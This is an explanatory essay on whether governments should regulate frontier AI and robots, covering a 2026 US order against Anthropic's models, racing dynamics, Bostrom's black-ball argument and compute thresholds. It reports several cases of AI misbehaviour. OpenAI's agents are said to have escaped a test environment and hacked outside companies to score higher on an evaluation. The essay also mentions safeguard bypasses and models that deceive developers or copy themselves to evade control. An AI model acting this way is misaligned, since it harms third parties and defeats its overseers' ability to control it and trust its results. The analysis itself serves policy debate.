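# Government regulation of robots and AI: protection against catastrophe or dangerous state control

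## The dispute and the terms it uses

Government regulation of AI and robots means the laws and official orders that govern who may build, sell or use them, and on what conditions. Much of it deals with everyday matters like privacy or the brakes on a driverless car, but the sharpest dispute is about catastrophe. Some people want governments to control the most capable AI because a failure could kill very many people. Others argue that rules cannot prevent the worst harms, that competition and ordinary law protect people better, or that a government that controlled this technology would itself be a catastrophic danger.

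A case from June 2026 has added to both fears. On June 9 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, an AI model built on the more powerful Mythos 5, with safeguards to keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone.

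David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that someone had found a way round the safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it, according to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead emphasised in the letter imposing the order that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaw was narrow and that rival public models could find the same software weaknesses. The department withdrew the order within three weeks, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*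 quoted Lutnick's announcement that the models no longer needed a licence.

Washington's removal of a frontier AI model can be read in two ways. On one reading, officials kept a hacking tool out of enemy hands. On the other, they took a product away from hundreds of millions of people with a Friday-afternoon letter that gave no details, and showed every other AI company who was in charge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* combines the two readings. It argues that private companies should not decide by themselves what risks society bears, but that this decision was arbitrary because it rested on no formal test and no agreed threshold of danger. The absence of a disaster cannot show which reading is right, because officials may have prevented one or none may have been coming.

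### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent tyranny, but lawmakers have also used the phrase for much smaller harms. *California SB 53* (2025), a law that makes AI developers disclose dangers, applies it to a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

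The California definition exempts lawful activity of the federal government. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, has a similar gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk focuses on AI systems that escape control, deceive people, copy themselves or spread dangerous capabilities, and the study excludes military uses. These definitions cover the harm that too little government control might do, but they also need to include tyranny to cover the harm that too much might do.

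A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which the system's behaviour conflicts with the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Under the wider definition, a model that faithfully helps a general overthrow a parliament is aligned with the general but misaligned with society. The narrower definition distinguishes AI that disobeys from AI that obeys the wrong person, two dangers that call for different remedies.

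### Models, weights and robots

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which determine how the program turns an input into an output. A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best that exist at the time.

A court needs a more precise definition than that, and several lawmakers have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies to a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) gives the same figure for HB 286, a Utah bill that failed in 2026, and for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. With a fixed number, a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, but computation is only an indirect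 measure of danger. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future, and they required a state department to review the definition every year. The World Internet Conference instead defined frontier AI by capability, with no fixed number, which tracks danger more closely but leaves developers less sure whether a rule applies to them.

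An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts such models about 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and warns that publication is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The June order had its effect in a single evening because customers used Fable and Mythos remotely, through a service that Anthropic could turn off. Nobody can turn off a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a government that wants to stop one has to act before it is published.

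A robot is a machine with sensors, motors and a system that controls them, which is increasingly an AI model. One type, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs commands to the motors. Because a model is software, its owner can copy it at almost no cost and use it to run thousands of robots. Waymo already uses the same driving software across its whole fleet of robotaxis.

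A careless human driver endangers one street, while a flaw in a model shared by many robots is present in all of them at once, which matters to people who fear a catastrophe. People who fear state control have a related concern, because whoever can alter the model, whether the manufacturer, a hacker or a ministry, can command every robot that runs it. Arguments about dangerous robots therefore tend to become arguments about the models inside them.

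### Capture and concentration of power

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are bent to serve the industry it oversees or the politicians who control it. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Kahn reported. People who make this complaint usually mean that a large firm talks up the danger so that governments will write rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. After the June order, suspicion fell on the government instead. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were acting on safety or trying to crush a company they disliked. Both suspicions are about motive, and a rule that serves somebody's interest can still prevent a disaster.

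Concentration of power is a shift of control over force, wealth or information to so few people that others can no longer check them. These people may be in a company or a government. Regulation is therefore an awkward remedy, because officials powerful enough to restrain a giant AI company may also be powerful enough to take it over.

### A ladder of government involvement

People who support or oppose "regulation" often have different measures in mind. The table lists the main ones, from the least government control over the technology to the most.

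| Rung | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts make a firm pay for harm after it has happened | A carmaker compensates drivers injured by its faulty brakes |
| Disclosure | A firm must publish or report what it knows about risks | California's SB 53 |
| Bans on particular uses | The law forbids an application, whatever the model | The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of social scoring |
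| Mandatory testing | A firm must test for dangers but needs no permission to release | The same act requires adversarial tests of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Licensing | A firm may not build or release a model without official permission | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs before sale |
| Part ownership | The state holds shares in the firm | The US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 |
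| Nationalisation | The state owns the technology outright | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material |

The order reflects how much officials may decide case by case, not how much each rule costs. A damages award can bankrupt a company that a disclosure rule would barely affect. SB 53 imposes several duties that do not let officials stop a release. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer, of any size, must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

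State control is government power to decide who may build, own or use a technology, as distinct from general rules that courts apply. Licensing is the least restrictive measure that clearly involves it. Mandatory testing is a borderline case, because much depends on who judges the results and what follows from a bad one. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, floated a form of state control in the spring of 2026 when he suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", as quoted by Just Security.

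The president's executive order of early June stopped short of this. It set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The action against Anthropic came ten days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only. De facto licensing means that firms need official approval in practice though no law requires it. It belongs on the licensing rung because of its effect on firms, and arguably higher because it leaves discretion to officials whom no statute holds to a standard. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* sees the same preference for broad executive discretion in the June order.

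Few people oppose every rung of the ladder. On taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded an order that had required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which was mainly a disclosure bill. Four months later the administration forced a model off the market. The administration may object more to states making AI policy than to Washington making it, which would reconcile these actions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws, none of them by statute.

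Anthropic protested how officials ordered it to suspend its models, but it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took nearly the same position in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. He said the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but that this decision did not meet the standard of a consistent, rules-based process.

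### Three separate questions

Much of the argument goes wrong because people answer one of three questions and think they have answered another. The first is whether rules can lower the risk of catastrophe. The second is whether something else, such as liability or competition between developers, lowers it more. The third is whether the power to enforce the rules creates a new risk. Someone who believes the June order kept a weapon from a hostile army has answered yes to the first question, but may still think the next president to hold that power will be more dangerous than the weapon.

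A rough sum shows how the answers combine. Let *r* be the number of percentage points by which a licensing rule cuts the chance of catastrophe, *a* the cut from the best alternative, and *s* the risk that the licensing power itself adds. If a country must choose between the two, the rule lowers overall risk more when *r* − *s* > *a*. Suppose the rule cuts the risk by 3 points and adds 1, while liability, the best alternative, cuts it by 1. Licensing then gives a net cut of 2 points, against 1 for liability. If licensing adds 2.5 points instead, its net cut falls to 0.5 and liability is better, even though the rule prevents catastrophe as well as before. If liability stays in place either way, adding the rule lowers overall risk only when its further cut is larger than *s*. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. The sum also leaves out ordinary costs and benefits, such as medicines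 that arrive late.

All three questions are largely about what would happen, so evidence may help answer them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's interview podcast into their premises. They compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found a direct contradiction in 82% of the pairs. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers podcast guests and concerns how dangerous AI is, not who should control it. On the third question in particular, how much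 liberty people would trade for safety is partly a matter of values, which forecasts cannot settle.

### Where the debate came from

The economist Bryan Caplan treated lasting totalitarian rule as a catastrophic risk in "The totalitarian threat" (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 for relying on competition and law rather than central control of AI. Bostrom, a philosopher, published "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" in 2019. The licensing debate reached a wide audience in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models.

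## The case for government regulation of dangerous AI

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency that would restrain the company he ran. Supporters of regulation see why a company might want this, since safety work costs money and delays products, and a firm that does it alone may lose customers to rivals that skip it. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) compared AI developers to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs and leave society to deal with the consequences. The paper called for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

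### Why a firm may not slow down alone

Suppose two firms, A and B, each have a new model and must either test it thoroughly or rush it out. The market will yield 100 in profit. The firms share it equally if they make the same choice, but a firm that rushes while its rival tests takes 80. Testing costs 10. Each rushed model also creates a risk of disaster, with an expected cost of 25 to each firm, whichever one released it. These numbers are invented to illustrate the problem.

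| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A loses 15, B gets 55 |
| A rushes | A gets 55, B loses 15 | Both get 0 |

Two firms, A and B, each choose whether to test an AI system or rush its release. If B tests, A earns 40 by testing and 55 by rushing. If B rushes, A loses 15 by testing and breaks even by rushing. B faces the same payoffs, so each firm does better by rushing whatever the other does. Both rush and earn nothing, when they could have earned 40 each by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to test does not solve it, because each firm still gains by breaking its word. A fine of 20 for rushing solves it. A firm that rushes then earns 35 instead of 40 if its rival tests, and loses 20 instead of 15 if its rival rushes. Both firms therefore test, pay no fine, and earn more than they would without the restriction.

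The result depends on how much of the harm falls on the firms themselves. With the other numbers unchanged, the dilemma exists only if each rushed model lowers each firm's payoff by between 5 and 40. Above 40, a firm will test out of self-interest, even without a law. Below 5, both firms do better racing than if both tested, because almost all the damage falls on other people, and they will probably lobby against any rule. The table leaves out the public's losses, so this may be the case in which the public most needs a rule.

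Many people in the industry say they face this kind of dilemma. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. OpenAI also backed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

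AI companies can sometimes pause despite competitive pressure. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A slowdown long enough for rivals to overtake a company is harder, and long-term spending commitments make it harder still. An opinion writer in Common Dreams wrote in autumn 2026 that Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable.

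A national law works less well if it binds A while B operates abroad, because A then tests and loses 15 while B rushes and makes 55. The public still faces one rushed model instead of two, but A's country may think the law is not worth having, and American firms and officials make this argument about China. The Common Dreams writer proposes a treaty. Cold War adversaries negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with international inspection, and AI inspectors could start with the few factories that make the most advanced chips. But the writer also reported that President Trump, after meeting President Xi in September, rejected cooperation on AI beyond a channel for communicating about incidents.

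The law may need to act before a release because punishing a firm in court afterwards may not remedy the harm. The same writer observed that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm after it happens. After a large enough catastrophe, the firm may have far too little money and the victims may be dead.

### Bostrom's black ball

A commercial race is only one way a technology could ruin everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back, because it cannot uninvent a technology. It has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

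Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to make that only nine states had nuclear weapons when he was writing. In the alternative history, anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. The government could have shut physics departments, but some of the banned students would have worked out the reason. It could have seized glass and batteries, but never all of them. Even if very few people wanted to blow up a city, they would have been enough to destroy a great many cities.

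Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Three features of the present order leave it exposed:

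- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every serious crime before it happens.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Human motives vary so much that many people and states will act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Easily made nuclear bombs would let individuals cause mass destruction, but a black ball might also tempt governments to do so. In the Cold War, each superpower knew that the other could strike back after an attack. If a first strike could have destroyed the enemy's whole arsenal, each side would have had a reason to attack first. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create similar incentives. He also describes a slower danger, in which millions of people each do slight damage that adds up to ruin, as with a much worse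 form of global warming. In another scenario he describes, a technology causes disaster by accident because it has a fatal flaw that nobody noticed.

A race can lead people to accept the risk of a catastrophic accident. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Bostrom asks what their leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition and settling the matter would have taken another ten years of study. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. They would have been in the same position as firm A, but with everyone on Earth at risk.

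He considers four possible solutions. One is to stop inventing things. He thinks this would be nearly impossible, and catastrophic if it succeeded, but he favours slowing particular dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones. Another is to change people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how powerful such a weapon will be, and if one user can kill billions, it matters little whether 1,000 people or 500 would use it.

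That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To stop lone attackers, states would have to detect and intercept almost anyone who started to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device round the neck that streams sound and video to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Policing alone would not stop a government from launching a first strike, so the world would also need an institution able to restrain states. He argues that it may be too late to start building these systems once the danger appears, because both take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

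Bostrom defends much less than the world surveillance state that readers often think he is calling for. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and says only that nobody should be at all confident that it is false. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require both policing and governance on an unprecedented scale, and that this is a reason in their favour, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He mentions the danger of tyranny, which a later section discusses, but leaves it to others to judge whether such policing and governance would be desirable once all the reasons are weighed.

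His more modest suggestions are closer to licensing. DNA synthesis machines make genetic material to order, and he proposes that a few closely monitored providers run them as a service, so that not just anyone can buy one. If a few firms control access to the dangerous equipment, the state needs to watch everybody else much less. The same reasoning supports regulating the few companies that can build frontier models now, before the dangerous abilities reach everyone with a computer. It applies best where attack is easier than defence. A model that finds software flaws also helps defenders repair them, whereas a new pathogen may spread much faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

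### How a government could act too late

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that the few companies may not remain the right place to act for long. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. He contrasts training a frontier model, which may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, with running it, which a single cluster of a few chips can do. A government that acts before training has to watch some very large buildings, while one that acts afterwards has to find every small group of chips that might hold a copy.

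Barnett's reference point is an international regime that prohibits training above a compute threshold. States would move all AI chips except small clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips, limit research that makes the threshold easier to evade, and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. He describes 15 developments, in four groups, that could make such a regime infeasible.

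Governments might fail to control all the chips. Smugglers leave no records, states might stockpile chips in advance, and some military data centres would be closed to inspectors. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, but the risk depends on the absolute amount outside them. In a few years, a missing 5% of the world's chips could be enough for a dangerous training run. Production is easier to monitor because a few factories make virtually all the best chips, though it could become more dispersed. Someone might also find a way to fool the monitoring equipment. Rival states might then trust each other only if the chips were switched off under inspection, and everyone would lose the benefit of existing models too.

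A threshold can also fail even if no chips are diverted. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many small clusters, each of which might be below the permitted size. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^24, far below California's threshold, after a little over four years at the lowest rate or a little over one year at the highest. A new kind of AI might need much less computation, and present models can already improve their answers by running for longer. Governments could try to restrict the research behind such advances, but researchers could move abroad, and AI systems may soon do the research themselves.

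The third group concerns what happens once a dangerous model exists. Deleting it may not reassure anybody, because developers save many copies during training and have no reliable way to prove to a rival state that all of them are gone. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once weights are stolen or published, they may be practically impossible to recall. A model that could copy itself between servers and obtain its own computing power would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet as countermeasures, and he doubts that even these would be sure to work.

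Finally, restraint might lack political support even if it remained possible. People and armies may come to depend on AI, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. Governments may refuse inspections or be unwilling to punish violations. Today the United States and China could plausibly make an agreement and get their allies to join, but that would be harder if more countries could build frontier models, and probably impossible if the two were at war.

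Barnett rates five of the 15 developments as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new kinds of AI, and the creation, release and self-directed spread of dangerous models. He also thinks nobody would recognise a point of no return until they had passed it. So he recommends that governments act now to track chips, keep chip-making concentrated, develop monitoring equipment, require developers to report what their models can do, and begin talks with rivals.

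This argument is only that governments should keep a choice open, so one can accept it without believing that today's models are dangerous. But the five recommendations would do little to slow the improvement of algorithms, which by Barnett's own account is among the hardest developments to reverse, so a government could adopt all five and still lose options. Using the option would also require far more than preserving it, because the full regime would involve limits on research, regular interviews with researchers and, in an extreme case, military force against a country that broke the agreement.

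### What Anthropic wants the law to require

Most proposals before legislators are far milder. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to go with the company's plan for a federal law. Until then Anthropic had mainly backed disclosure laws, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that the evidence they produced would lead to better-aimed rules later. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Experience with its own voluntary safety policy had also made it distrust fixed lists of requirements. Rules that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were not on the list, and laws are much harder to revise than company policies.

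Amodei now thinks that time has come, chiefly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, the model found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. This is strong evidence about hacking, but Amodei relied more on forecasts for biological weapons and loss of control. The following month, the escape of OpenAI's agents provided some concrete evidence for the fear about control.

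His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft in the United States. Planes are useful machines that can kill many people if someone designs or flies them badly, and he wants frontier models to pass technical tests as planes do. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Tests would cover four risks:

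- Biological weapons: a model could make it easier and cheaper to develop a dangerous virus.
- Hacking: a model could find and exploit flaws in the software of hospitals or power grids.
- Loss of control: a model could act in ways its developer cannot stop.
- Automated research: AI could speed up the development of AI, and with it the other three risks.

The developer would test its own models first and publish a summary, along with a report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would also have to engage at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models and question the developer, then publish a review stating any disagreement about the level of risk. Because a company might look for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign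 the best ones at random when the stakes are high. Anthropic admits that there is not yet a mature supply of qualified evaluators.

A government agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, compromised or short of time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, block further model releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Amodei's essay calls for this power. The framework more tentatively presents it as a set of options, suggests ways to prevent its abuse, and allows governments to start with lighter measures. Neither version amounts to full licensing. A manufacturer needs an FAA certificate before it can sell a new type of airliner, whereas Anthropic's framework does not require a permit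 for each release.

OpenAI published a rival plan eight days before Anthropic's. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which a member introduced in the House on July 23, also proposes testing (Digital Policy Alert, *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting*, 2026). The bill defines a critical safety incident much as Anthropic does, and includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

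Barnett's argument exposes a gap in Anthropic's plan, because a model can be stolen before an agency blocks its release. Anthropic would address this by requiring strong security and making risk reports cover any substantially riskier models that a company uses internally. If a foreign intelligence service gets past this security, blocking the release will come too late. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures.

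### Whether Anthropic is regulating its rivals

Anthropic would profit from some kinds of regulation. Sacks made his charge of regulatory capture in October 2025, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), and repeated it in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only rich companies could pay for independent testing and that limits on open models would drive smaller firms out. A writer in The New Republic who wanted stringent regulation of Anthropic and OpenAI also warned that their chief executives have a financial interest in a version that preserves their business.

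In a long post on X that month, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, for example by testing frontier models more rigorously than less advanced ones. He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because better models need more computing power and few firms can afford it. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that he conceded open-weight models help a little, but said they mainly shift power to whoever has the most chips.

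The thresholds in Anthropic's proposed framework partly support Amodei. If compliance cost every covered firm $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a firm with $500 million in revenue and 0.04% at one with $50 billion. Without an exemption, the burden would fall hardest on small challengers, as the critics fear, but Anthropic's proposal exempts them. However, Amodei overstated the case when he said that California's SB 53 completely exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue, because its incident-reporting duty also applies to them.

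The exemption for smaller firms answers the charge of self-interest, but it also weakens the protection. A firm that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on research could train a model as dangerous as Anthropic's and publish its weights without the required tests. In the payoff table's terms, it could rush while its larger rivals paid to test. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, which would close much of the gap but impose some of the cost on the smaller firms that the exemption was meant to spare.

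## The case that regulation cannot reach the harms that matter

The gap left by Anthropic's exemption for smaller firms is one instance of a general difficulty, the targeting problem. An inspector can enforce a rule only if it names something she can observe, such as a company's revenue or the amount of computation in a training run. But the behaviour people fear has not yet appeared in any AI system, and it may appear in a situation that no tester has thought of. Lawmakers therefore have to use something observable as a stand-in for the danger, and sceptics argue that all the available stand-ins are poor.

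Ordinary safety law, like AI regulation, restricts things that predict harm. Governments limit speed because they know from a century of crash records that it predicts deaths. Nobody has similar records of AI catastrophes, so regulators can't use past cases to work out what predicts them.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a more general reason for doubt in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that much of the knowledge needed for good decisions is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and that a central authority cannot collect it all. For example, an engineer who has worked on a model for a year knows things about it that will never appear in a report to a regulator. Hayek's remedy was to leave decisions to such people and let prices coordinate them. For AI, this remedy is less convincing than his account of the problem, because if nobody has seen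 a dangerous behaviour, the engineer does not know about it and prices do not reflect it.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related trap in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries most about acting too early. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape an industry in ways that later ones cannot easily undo. For example, open-weight models might keep AI companies from becoming too powerful, and a law aimed at some other danger might suppress them. Ball's point was that nobody knows yet whether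 open models will turn out to be helpful or terrible.

### What machine-safety law can reach

Physical robots are the easiest case for a regulator. If a factory robot might crush a worker's hand, an inspector can measure the force of its arm, check for a safety guard and test the emergency stop. If a sensor is faulty, the maker can identify the batch and recall it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Under the new regulation, a machine that learns must stay within the task and space its maker defined, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Makers must protect safety software against tampering, and an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning.

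Anyone who substantially modifies a machine, including by changing its software, takes on a manufacturer's duties. But changes that the original manufacturer foresaw or planned do not count as substantial modifications. The manufacturer is supposed to consider those changes in its risk assessment before sale, which is hard to do well for an update it will write three years later.

One update can change a whole fleet overnight. In October 2021 Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software to owners who were testing it, and a communication fault between two chips made some of their cars brake for no reason. Tesla quickly withdrew the update and recalled 11,704 cars. The recall system worked, but it helped that the fault showed up as scattered false alarms and that Tesla could send the repair the same way it had sent the update.

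A shared flaw might give no such warning. Suppose that each of 10,000 robots has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure on any day. If the failures are independent, one robot fails about every 100 days, and investigators can study it and fix the rest. If the flaw is instead in the robots' shared software, there is a one-in-a-million chance on any day that all 10,000 fail together. The average failure rate per robot is the same in both cases, so a product standard that limits that rate would treat the two fleets as equally safe, although only the second could produce a massacre.

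### Computing power as the trigger

Any rule for AI models, including those inside robots, needs a criterion for which models it covers. Computing power is the most popular choice because chips and electricity are easy to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The higher figure, California's threshold for a frontier model, already looks dated because leading companies are releasing models that fall below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

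One reason is that developers now rely less on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. They get much of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI, a research group quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

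The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor foresaw part of this problem when GPT-4 was the leading model. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they point out that malicious developers will not apply for a licence, so the government has to monitor data centres to find unlicensed training runs. As training gets cheaper, dangerous runs get smaller and harder to tell from ordinary ones, and finding them requires increasingly intrusive surveillance as well as international cooperation. They write that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but "would, at most, buy a few years of time".

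Their evidence was that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips over 60 days. At the highest rental price they list, training would have cost about $2.3 million, which a great many organisations could still afford.

Newer estimates show a faster decline. In the Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

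These are prices for using a model, not for training one. They matter most to someone who already has access to a dangerous model, perhaps because its developer published the weights. The average also includes a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* explains that the price of a new capability falls by about 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% after two years. Some of the early fall may be the loss of a scarcity premium.

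How long a cost barrier lasts depends heavily on how fast the cost falls. Suppose a dangerous ability costs $100 million, which only a few firms can afford, and that at $1 million there would be too many buyers to police. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, this 100-fold drop takes ln 100 / ln *f* years.

| Rate of decline | Yearly factor | Time to fall 100-fold |
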